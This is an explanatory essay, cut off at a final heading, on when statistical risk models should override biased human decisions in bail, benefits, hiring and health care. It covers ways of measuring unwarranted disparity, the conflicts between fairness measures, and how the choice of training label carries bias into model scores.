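# When a model should overrule a biased human decision, and how to guard against machine errors nobody challenges

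## Biased people, imperfect models and what counts as an improvement

Courts, employers, welfare offices and child-protection agencies make decisions about people based on forecasts. A bail judge must assess whether a defendant will come back for trial, and a call screener whether a child is in danger. These judgements vary between officials and often fall harder on one group than on another. Many agencies therefore give their staff a statistical model, which turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction, usually a risk score that ranks cases by how likely some outcome is. Kentucky's courts have used one since 1976. Most criminal risk tools now in use are still fairly simple statistical formulas rather than machine learning, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), *Man and Machine*, though the company that sells COMPAS, the best-known tool in the United States, publishes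 little about how it works.

A model can pull unequal decisions closer together. It can also carry an old bias into every case it scores.

### How a model enters a decision

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) summarises work by the economist Alex Albright, who sorts decisions by how heavily they rely on a model. At one end, the official sees no model output. When the model is used as advice, the official sees a prediction and decides what to do about it. The prediction may also come with a recommended action, which serves as a default that the official can change. At the other end, a rule converts the score directly into an outcome and no person decides the case.

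Turning advice into a default can change decisions a good deal, even when the predictions stay the same. Kentucky's judges already saw whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state legislature recommended release without money bail for the low and moderate bands. In the months before the law, 90% of cases fell in those bands, but judges granted release without money bail in only 32% of them. Albright compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with defendants just above it. Lenient decisions rose by 50% just below the line and did not change above it. Albright interprets this as a shift in blame, because judges could now point to the legislature if a defendant they released absconded.

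The legal scholar Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) argues in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that many discrimination risks are similar in partial and full automation, because people may go along with a computer that seems infallible (automation bias) or may want to reduce their own responsibility.

The word "override" has two opposite meanings here. In a model override, the model's result replaces the decision a person made or would have made, as when a benefits system stops a payment that a caseworker would have continued. In a human override, a person departs from the model's recommendation, as when a Kentucky judge sets money bail for a defendant in the moderate band. Every disagreement ends in a model override under full automation, but under a default this happens only when the official doesn't make the effort to object.

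### The people who decide now

Whether a model counts as an improvement depends on what it is compared with. Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguishes between real human decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, and imagined ones in a world without discrimination. It is easy to fault a model by comparing it with a decision-maker who has no prejudices and makes no mistakes, but no agency employs such a person. His example is a British medical school that in the 1980s selected applicants with a program trained on its own past admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as had the staff whose choices it copied. Being roughly as biased as the staff was little reason to use the program, because the school could have corrected the pattern instead of automating it.

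A realistic comparison has to cover people alone, the model alone, and people using the model, because results for one arrangement do not carry over to another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a tool may predict well and still not beat judges, and that even a tool that beats judges may not improve their decisions when it only advises them.

Two field experiments disagree about whether a model's advice improves human decisions, though neither supports handing the decision over entirely. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings at which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that seeing the scores did not change the judge's rate of wrong decisions. Always following the tool's recommendation would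 have done worse, largely by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. *Better Together?* (2025), an experiment in child protection, had more favourable results. Without the model, staff opened investigations at a rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children. Staff who had the model produced smaller gaps than unaided staff did, and smaller gaps than the model would have produced alone. The model alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided staff did. An agency cannot tell from a model's accuracy whether its advice will help.

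### Accuracy, consistency and equal treatment

A new arrangement may get more cases right, treat like cases alike more often, or narrow the gaps between groups. People tend to treat these as a single goal, but improving one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Unaided officials can look weakest on consistency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. When similar cases were matched, magistrates reached the same result as in their own earlier case 76% of the time. Two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

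A fixed model ends that lottery because it always gives the same output for the same inputs. But consistent decisions can still be bad, as they would be if a county jailed everybody. Some of the variation among people also has reasons behind it. Manchanda and colleagues found that, depending on the magistrate, 2% to 33% of decisions could not be reproduced by any good simple rule. They read the hearing records for a sample of these, and every one was explained by an error in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. A model limited to the database would not have had the information needed to account for these decisions.

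Accuracy, the share of cases decided correctly, can also be misleading. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that if fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is useless even though it is right more than 95% of the time.

The idea that a formula can be more accurate than an expert is almost a century old. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took the files of 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour or against him. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons, and in all of them the formula equalled or beat the expert. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a formula giving every factor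 the same weight could outdo expert intuition. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies. The formula was more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the expert was more accurate in 8, although in most of the studies the expert had extra information. A recent meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, found the same for criminal offending across 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgements. These results are averages, and Dane County shows that a particular tool can do worse than a particular judge. They also concern the accuracy of predictions, which is a separate matter from whether the formulas treated groups equally.

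### Errors, gaps and missing outcomes

A false positive means acting against someone without grounds, such as when a court jails a defendant who would have returned for trial. A false negative means failing to act when there were grounds, such as when a screener closes a call about a child who is in danger.

A raw gap is the difference in how often two groups receive some treatment. New York City's judges, for example, released white defendants before trial 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Part of such a gap may reflect real differences in the share of each group that would miss court or be arrested again. The unwarranted disparity is the gap that remains between members of the two groups whose true outcomes would be the same. The most conservative estimate in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) puts New York's unwarranted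 disparity at 4.2 of the 6.8 points.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) trained a model on New York cases, without race among its inputs, and set it to release as many people as the judges did. Its recommendations showed a raw racial gap of 10.4 points, of which 7.9 were unwarranted disparity. Replacing the judges with that model would have increased unwarranted disparity.

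The bias gets in through the other inputs. Suppose that heavier policing has left Black defendants with half a conviction more, on average, than white defendants who would behave identically if released. If the model adds four points of risk per conviction, this input alone adds two points to the average Black defendant's score. In an additive model like this, each input contributes its racial gap among people with the same true outcome, multiplied by its weight, and the total disparity is the sum of these contributions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, started with a conventional model that scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They removed the disparity by subtracting the racial gap from each input, and they also corrected for the missing data on how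 jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The new model was both fairer and more accurate, with a squared prediction error 12.1% lower than the old one's. However, the method has to use race explicitly, and its standing in American law is unclear.

Hidden outcomes are a general problem that researchers call selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for the people a decision let through. A court finds out whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a jailed one would have. The same problem arises with rejected job applicants and refused borrowers. McKay points out that officials therefore have a reason to err on the harsh side, because only their lenient mistakes come to light and embarrass them. Selective labels also prevent researchers from calculating an official's or a model's error rate directly from the records. One way around this is to compare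 judges of different leniency who are assigned similar cases.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Two reasonable tests of equal treatment can give opposite results even when every outcome is known. For example, a model might flag cases for action in two groups of 100 people each.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that need action | 40 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 32 | 8 |
| Cases that need no action | 60 | 90 |
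| Of these, flagged | 12 | 18 |
| False-positive rate | 12 of 60 = 20% | 18 of 90 = 20% |
| False-negative rate | 8 of 40 = 20% | 2 of 10 = 20% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 12 of 44 = 27% | 18 of 26 = 69% |

The model flags 44 people in X and 26 in Y, a raw gap of 18 points. The unwarranted disparity is zero because, in both groups, people who need action have an 80% chance of being flagged and those who don't need it have a 20% chance. But an official who acts on a flag in Group Y will be wrong more than two times in three. This is only because fewer people in Y need action, so the 20% chance of a mistaken flag applies to more people.

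One could try to make flags equally reliable in both groups. If the model still finds 8 of the 10 real cases in Y, it can then wrongly flag only 3 of the other 90 people. That makes 27% of flags wrong in each group and lowers Y's false-positive rate to about 3%. A person in X who has done nothing to warrant action is then six times as likely to be flagged as such a person in Y.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the relation that forces this:

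FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly need action. If two groups have different base rates but flags are right equally often in both, the false-positive and false-negative rates cannot both match across the groups. This was the central issue in the 2016 dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. The developer, then called Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable labels had to produce unequal error rates.

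In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in general. A score can indicate the same risk in both groups, and also be equally high on average for people with the same true outcome, only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The proof does not depend on how the score is produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software. Failing one of these tests therefore counts against a model only if the people it would replace do better on that test.

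*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives another reason to treat false-positive rates with care, which is that they depend on who is in the pool. If Group X gained 60 people who plainly need no action and whom the model never flags, its false-positive rate would halve from 20% to 10%, even though the same 12 people would still be wrongly flagged. A difference in this rate between two groups may therefore come from the mix of risks in each group rather than from a model that is worse for one of them. Comparing officials and the model on the same cases avoids part of this problem because the pool is identical for both.

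The right test depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Someone who could be jailed or investigated without cause will naturally ask how often innocent people like them are flagged. An official with a limited number of investigators will want to know how often a flag is right. An agency has to choose the test before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the one its preferred option passes.

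### The practitioner's question

The decision to let a model overrule people usually falls to a court administrator or the head of a benefits office, who cannot see inside the model. That person has to judge whether replacing the human decision with the model's result would reduce wrong and unequal treatment in the cases the office handles, given its staff and the model errors that nobody will catch.

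The practitioner first measures the unwarranted disparity in the staff's current decisions. Next, the practitioner finds out what the model really predicts, tests it from outside, and compares it with people on the same cases. The practitioner then estimates how many of the model's errors would go unchallenged and weighs them against the bias it would correct. If the model still looks worth using, the office needs rules for human overrides, a way for the people affected to appeal, and a pilot that it is prepared to stop.

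## Measuring the bias in the decisions people make now

An office's records will usually show a raw gap between groups, but not how much of it is unwarranted disparity. Researchers have four main ways to find out. They can send officials applications that differ only in a name, have staff re-read old files with the group markers removed, compare officials who get similar cases by chance, or check how approved people from each group turned out. These methods detect different things, so an office can pass one and fail another.

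### Matched applications

In a matched-application study, researchers write fictitious applications of equal quality, randomly assign them names typical of different groups, and count the replies each group receives. With enough applications, chance differences average out, and any remaining difference in reply rates must come from the names.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, which is 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants.

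The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a method that should wrongly flag about one in 20. These companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. The average gender gap was close to zero because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2021) found the same pattern among individual jobs, where most showed little discrimination and a few showed a lot.

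*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, July 2026) examined which kinds of job have the largest callback gaps. In 2016 and 2017, the researchers sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements. In management jobs, Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men had callback rates 18% to 28% lower than white men with equivalent CVs. For Black men, the gap was 5.1 percentage points in management and 1.7 points in office support. The researchers also gave some applicants, chosen at random, an extra credential such as programming and data skills. In jobs that employers can screen against fixed criteria, two of these credentials narrowed the gap by about four points, enough to close it. They had no effect on the gap in jobs where screening depends on personal judgement. The researchers could not assign the type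 of job at random, so some other difference between the jobs may explain part of that contrast.

Matched applications only work where officials judge strangers from written applications. When the contact rate is 24%, a study needs roughly 6,500 applications per group, by the standard formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The method also tests only the first step, so an employer could pass it and still discriminate at interview.

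Researchers can't change the name of a real defendant in court, so they use invented cases to study bias in the justice system. Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019), in *Race and Class*, gave prosecutors case descriptions that varied the defendant's race and class or left them out. They found no substantial bias. Robertson told ScienceBlog that the result surprised the team and suggested that years of scrutiny and training might explain it. Prosecutors may also be more careful with a researcher's case than with the many real cases they handle in a week.

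A more basic limit is that matched files differ only in the name, so a matched test cannot detect bias in the record itself, such as the extra convictions that heavier policing produces. A judge who takes every conviction at face value will pass the test, even though the judge's real decisions contain an unwarranted disparity.

### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, staff decide real cases again after someone removes names, physical descriptions and other signs of group membership from the files. If the gap between groups shrinks, those details were influencing decisions.

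Since 2025, California has required a version of this: prosecutors must make a first charging decision from a police report without names or any mention of race or skin colour. The law is meant to prevent bias, but the same procedure can also be used to measure it. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) report in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* that prosecutors' offices used the researchers' redaction program on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

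An earlier pilot shows how hard that is with a few hundred cases. In *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021), prosecutors at a large district attorney's office recorded a provisional decision on the redacted report and a final one on the full file. In cases handled the ordinary way, prosecutors charged 56% of Black suspects and 49% of white suspects. In the 400 or so cases that began with a blind review, they charged 52% of Black suspects and 55% of white suspects. The gap went from 7 points against Black suspects to 3 points in their favour, but the published error ranges imply a margin of about 13 points either way on that 10-point swing, so it could all be chance. Six years of earlier records from the same office, adjusted for the charges and the suspect's history, also showed no significant racial difference.

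Redacted decisions also need to be compared with decisions by other people who read the same papers with the racial markers left in. The prosecutors in the pilot favoured charging in 68% of cases when they had only the redacted report, and in 57% once they had seen the full file. The full file added photographs, video and later reports as well as the suspect's race, so nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to race.

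*What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (Uchida, 2025) ran such a test on 657 academic papers. Each went to two randomly chosen reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. Hiding the names helped early-career applicants and those from institutions outside the top 20. Comparing the two versions also shows whose scores change. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, reviewers scored applications to the US National Institutes of Health on a scale where lower is better. Redaction cut the gap between Black applicants and a random set of white applicants from 0.37 points to 0.16, mostly because white applicants' scores got worse by 0.25. Black applicants' scores hardly changed.

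Redaction does not remove every clue to a suspect's race. Walia and colleagues tested how well a statistical model could tell which of two suspects from the same county was not white. With all the information in the original reports, the model was right 82% of the time. That fell to 70% without the details California requires offices to remove, and to 63% when the researchers also removed locations and further physical descriptions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Readers who can still guess a suspect's race can still act on it, so a test of bias that relies on redaction will tend to understate the bias. Walia and colleagues also note that blinded readers may assume every suspect belongs to the disadvantaged group and treat them all more harshly.

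Blinding could also widen the gap if some prosecutors have been offsetting unequal treatment at earlier stages, such as arrest, because they can no longer do so once the markers are removed. *Justice without Sight?*, an article on the California law, reports a related concern that race-blind charging might hinder other reforms that rely on recognising racial disparities. A randomised trial of race-blind charging should give better evidence. Its funder, Arnold Ventures, described it as covering up to a dozen offices in three states. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently finished, but they gave no results.

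### Spread between officials

When a rota or a draw assigns cases, each official gets roughly the same mix, so large differences in their decisions must come from the officials. Some police forces have used this reasoning to flag possible bias. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes "internal benchmarks", which compare an officer's stops with those of colleagues patrolling the same area at the same time.

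Spread between officials shows inconsistency, which is not the same as bias. Suppose one benefits officer stops 70% of claims and another stops 30%, each at the same rate for both groups. A claimant's result depends heavily on which officer decides, yet neither group does worse. In another office, every officer stops 60% of one group's claims and 40% of the other's. Those officers show no spread, but they may all be biased. A single official can also be inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use "noise" for the influence of fatigue, a defendant's demeanour and other cues that carry little or no information.

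Each official's gap between groups is therefore worth calculating, as well as their overall rate. Two offices with five officials each might both have an average gap of 10 points. In one, all five officials have a gap of about 10. In the other, four have no gap and the fifth has a gap of 50.

When each official decides only a few cases, their refusal rates can easily differ by chance. An official who refuses half of all claims in the long run could refuse anywhere from about 35% to 65% of a batch of 40. Specialisation can also create differences. In the charging pilot, narcotics cases went to a few expert prosecutors, whose figures would differ from their colleagues' for that reason alone. Even a real difference between officials cannot show which of them is right. With random assignment and a very large number of cases, researchers can also estimate unwarranted disparity, as Arnold, Dobbie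 and Hull did for New York's judges.

### Outcome tests and their flaw

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decisions by their results. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, the members of that group who get loans will repay more often. This outcome test needs no information about rejected applicants, so selective labels do not rule it out. It can also detect unfairness that a matched test misses. If a lender treats one group's unfairly bad records as accurate, the people it approves from that group will tend to repay more often than their records suggest.

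However, the test can wrongly indicate a double standard. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is under 20%, whatever their group, and 100 people from each group get a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at 5% risk | 80 people, 4 defaults | 20 people, 1 default |
| Approved at 15% risk | 20 people, 3 defaults | 80 people, 12 defaults |
| All approved | 7 defaults in 100 | 13 defaults in 100 |

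The lender applied the same 20% limit on risk to both groups. Group A's borrowers default about half as often as group B's because most of A's were far below that limit and most of B's were close to it. The outcome test therefore wrongly suggests that the lender demanded more of A and favoured B, a problem statisticians call infra-marginality. A double standard would show up among the riskiest people the lender was willing to approve, and in both groups those people had a 15% risk.

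Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, propose a fix that needs only simple counts. They infer discrimination against a group only if the lender approves a smaller share of that group's applicants and those approved also do better. Suppose 125 people from A and 200 from B had applied, and the lender approved 80% of A and 50% of B. The approval rates don't point to bias against A, so the combined test is inconclusive.

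The repair assumes that risk is about equally easy to judge in both groups. If 250 people from A and 150 from B had applied, the lender would have approved 40% of A and 67% of B. Both signs would then wrongly point to bias against A, even though the bar is still 20% for everyone. Most of A's applicants in this version are either very safe or clearly too risky, so their risk is easier to judge. Gaebler and Goel found that their formal version of the condition held approximately in data from lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions.

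Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California. Here, the evidence of discrimination is that police search a group more often but find contraband less often. They found such evidence for Black people in 33 of 56 agencies. The plain outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies were discriminating against white people, which conflicts with most other research on police searches. A more complex alternative, the threshold test, estimates the bar and the distribution of risk together, but *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) warns that it requires considerable statistical knowledge.

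Every version of the outcome test depends on the agency recording outcomes fairly. Whether a search turned up drugs is reasonably clear, but rearrest is less so because it depends partly on where the police patrol.

### What a small office can run

An office with a few hundred closed files can run a blind re-review with a comparison reading. A test using matched applications would need thousands. An outcome test with 100 approvals per group could not reliably distinguish a 7% default rate from a 13% one, because the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points.

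The office draws 300 past files at random, half from each group, and makes two copies of each. A clerk removes names, addresses and other markers of group from one copy. Redacting by hand is slow. In the charging pilot, 30 police narratives contained 2,994 items to redact, or about 100 each. Two people then read the unredacted copy and two others read the redacted one. The office assigns readers at random, excludes whoever originally handled the case, and has each reader record a decision without discussing it with the others.

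Having two people read each copy separates noise from the effect of the markers, because hidden names can't explain a disagreement about identical copies. In *Equity and Fairness of Single- versus Double-Blind Review*, 530 submissions each received both a blind and an ordinary review, and only 40% of the top choices for talks were the same. Some of that mismatch would have appeared between any two sets of reviewers.

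With 300 files, the office can estimate to within about 5 points how often two readers of the same copy disagree. Its estimate of bias will be rougher: if such readers disagree on 30% of files, the margin of error on the change in the gap between groups is about 9 points. The office could detect a large bias, but it would miss one as small as the average that Kline and colleagues found among employers, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the staff are fair. Staff may also take more care when they know they are being tested, so the office should compare the gap in the marked readings with the gap in the original decisions on the same files.

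### Which findings justify looking at a model

If the readers disagree a lot but the groups fare equally, the office has a noise problem. Written criteria and a second reader for borderline cases cost less than a model and are easier to reverse. Clear criteria may also reduce bias, since Braun and colleagues found smaller callback gaps in jobs where employers could screen applicants on verifiable facts. If staff still disagree widely with these in place, a model is worth considering for its consistency, provided its predictions are accurate.

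When a large gap comes from one or two officials, supervisors can retrain those officials, check their decisions or move them to other work. Letting a model overrule everyone would also change the decisions of officials who are fair.

An office has the best reason to consider a model when most of its staff share a stable bias, because there are no fairer colleagues to take over the cases. Even then, it should first look at the decisions staff made on the redacted copies. If the gap disappeared, permanent redaction may be enough, although it can be expensive. San Francisco's district attorney put the cost of starting race-blind charging at $1.4 million, according to Law360. If the gap remained and the outcome data suggest that it is unwarranted, the cause is probably in the recorded facts or in how staff weigh them, and hiding names will not fix that. A model might fix it, but not if it was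 trained on the same officials' past decisions.

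## Finding out what the model was trained to predict

To train a model, a developer gathers past cases and gives each one a label, which is the value the model should predict. Software then adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Anything that shaped the labels, including prejudice, therefore shapes the scores, whatever the supplier calls the product. A "fraud risk" score might predict proven fraud, a caseworker's suspicion or a decision to stop payment.

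A label can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines a company that wants software to pick out good employees and defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, traffic will make them late more often. The model will rate them lower even if they do better work than their colleagues.

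### Labels that record past decisions

The easiest label to obtain is often officials' past decisions. Rambachan and Roth (2019) note in *Bias In, Bias Out* that developers commonly use past decisions as the label for hiring software. The British medical school's program also copied past decisions, which is how it came to reject the same people as the school's staff.

A model trained to imitate judges can be more consistent than any one of them because their one-off lapses largely cancel out over thousands of cases, but any bias the judges share remains in the model.

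Turning the prediction into a yes or no can enlarge the bias. Suppose officials refuse 45% of borderline claims from group A and 55% of equally good claims from group B. If the model's inputs reveal the group and the model always gives the more likely answer, it will grant every borderline claim from A and refuse every one from B, widening the gap in refusal rates from 10 percentage points to 100.

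The pooled records, and so the model, would look the same if one of five officials caused the whole gap. The model would then apply that official's bias to every borderline claim, although that official had decided only a fifth of them.

### Outcomes that officials did not shape

A model is more likely to correct bias when its label comes from someone other than the people whose decisions it will replace. For instance, a court's attendance record depends little on the judge's opinion of the defendant. If judges overestimate how often one group misses court, the attendance records of the people they release can reveal the error.

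A medical study by Pierson and colleagues shows how much the source of the label can matter. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles it out because they built their model specifically to remedy a health disparity. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. The extra pain could come from stress and other causes outside the knee, or from damage that the radiologists' grading scale misses, since doctors developed the scale decades ago in white British populations.

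In 2021, the researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray images from 2,877 patients, using each patient's own pain score as the label. They tested it on 11,320 images from another 1,295 patients. Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse for pain on a 100-point scale than other patients. Among patients whose X-rays received the same grade from radiologists, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades explained 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same model score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the model explained 43%. Training a model to match the radiologists' grades would not have encouraged it to detect what they overlooked.

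The choice of patients in the training data also mattered. A model trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with about 4.9 times for models trained on mixed sets of the same size. The researchers also estimated that using the model's score in place of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. They did not test whether those patients would benefit.

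There is some doubt about what such a model picks up. *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) describes models that could "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans from knee X-rays in the same collection, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* attributes this to irrelevant clues, such as differences between X-ray machines. The pain researchers had looked for such shortcuts. They found no sign that their model relied on one recruitment site, and it also predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups. But they could not say which features of the knee it used, and it explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

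Few researchers have since used pain as the label. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of models that predict how knee arthritis will develop, and only three of them predicted pain. The most accurate models predicted surgery, which depends partly on a patient's insurance, access to care and race. High accuracy can come from choosing a label that is easy to predict. All but one of the studies trained their models on the Osteoarthritis Initiative, whose participants were about 79% white, and only nine tested them on independent data. The reviewers concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

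A model can treat people unequally even if officials did not shape the label it was trained to predict, because bias can also enter through the inputs. This happened in the New York bail model that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trained to predict defendants' misconduct.

### Biased measures with neutral names

Records of arrests and medical spending reflect both the person and how the police or the health system treated them. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) compared state patrol stops in which officers had recorded the same driver's race differently. Across three American states, a driver was more likely to be searched or arrested when the officer perceived them as Hispanic rather than white. In a model trained to predict arrest, that difference would count as a difference in the drivers' behaviour.

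The model's predictions can then make the records worse. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes police who watch an immigrant neighbourhood more closely than others with the same amount of crime. The police therefore record more crime there, and the higher figures become a reason to send more officers.

The best-documented case of a biased label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Choosing equally sick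 patients from both groups would have raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The developer had left race out of the inputs but trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Caring for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than caring for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including obstacles to getting care and lower trust in doctors. A model that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

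To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same records and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
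| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of flagged patients who were Black, while making the model only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had little warning that the choice mattered so much.

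Doctors made the final decision on whether to enroll many of the patients, but they corrected little of the score's racial bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with the same score had been picked at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been picked.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried training the model to predict a combination of health and cost, and changed nothing else. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. When the study came out, they were working on another version for the company to use.

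### When selection reverses the bias

Biased officials also influence which cases have a label. Rambachan and Roth show that this can help rather than harm the group the officials are biased against.

Their main example is police searches. Officers decide whom to search based partly on recorded facts, such as age and location, and partly on unrecorded behaviour. They search anyone who seems likely enough to be carrying contraband, but biased officers apply a lower threshold to Black people. The developer learns whether someone was carrying contraband only if an officer searched them.

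Suppose officers stop 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians whose recorded details are the same. In each group, 20 people behave very suspiciously, and 10 of them carry contraband. Another 30 seem slightly suspicious, and 6 of them carry it. The other 50 behave normally, and 2 of them carry it. The true contraband rate is therefore 18% in both groups. The officers search everyone who behaves very suspiciously, but they search the slightly suspicious people only if they are Black.

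| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Found with contraband | 10 | 16 |
| Prediction if the label is contraband, among people searched | 10 of 20 = 50% | 16 of 50 = 32% |
| Prediction if the label is being searched, among everyone | 20% | 50% |
| Prediction if the label is being searched and found with contraband, among everyone | 10% | 16% |

A model trained only on the searches gives these white pedestrians a risk of 50% and the Black pedestrians 32%. Both figures are too high, because officers mostly searched people whose behaviour looked suspicious and the model has no data on behaviour. The error is smaller for Black people because the officers' bias led them to search many who were less suspicious. If they had searched all 100 Black pedestrians, the model would have given the correct figure of 18%. An outcome test would treat the lower success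 rate among Black people as evidence against the officers, but in this model it gives Black people a lower risk score.

The other two labels pass the officers' bias on to the model. A model trained to predict who gets searched copies that bias. The last label treats everyone the officers did not search as if they carried nothing, so the group that officers search more appears to carry more. A benefits agency makes the same mistake if it counts every uninvestigated claim as honest. Removal into foster care is a similar label, because it depends on what officials decided as well as on what happened to the child.

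Rambachan and Roth tested the argument on New York police records from 2008 to 2013, which covered more than 350,000 searches. They deleted the results of some searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias, and they left the officers' stated reasons for each stop out of the final models. As the simulated bias against Black people increased, the model trained to predict contraband among people who were searched put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels put more of them there.

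The reversal can also happen when bias produces fewer records. A manager who demands more of Black applicants will hire only those with unusual strengths, some of which do not appear on a CV. Those hires will tend to perform well, so a model trained on employees' performance will rate later Black applicants more highly. This assumes the firm measures performance fairly. If it uses supervisors' ratings, they could reintroduce the bias.

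The result depends on several other conditions. The police must record search results honestly, without planting or ignoring evidence. The officers' unrecorded impressions must carry real information, and their bias must consist of requiring different levels of suspicion to search people of different races. The model needs race or other inputs that reveal it, because otherwise the effect could go either way. If officials had favoured a group, the model could treat that group more harshly.

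A reversal doesn't make the decisions right either. In the example, both groups carry contraband equally often, yet an agency that searched the people with the highest scores first would start with white people. The practitioner needs to know which cases the labels came from as well as what the labels recorded.

### Working out the label from outside

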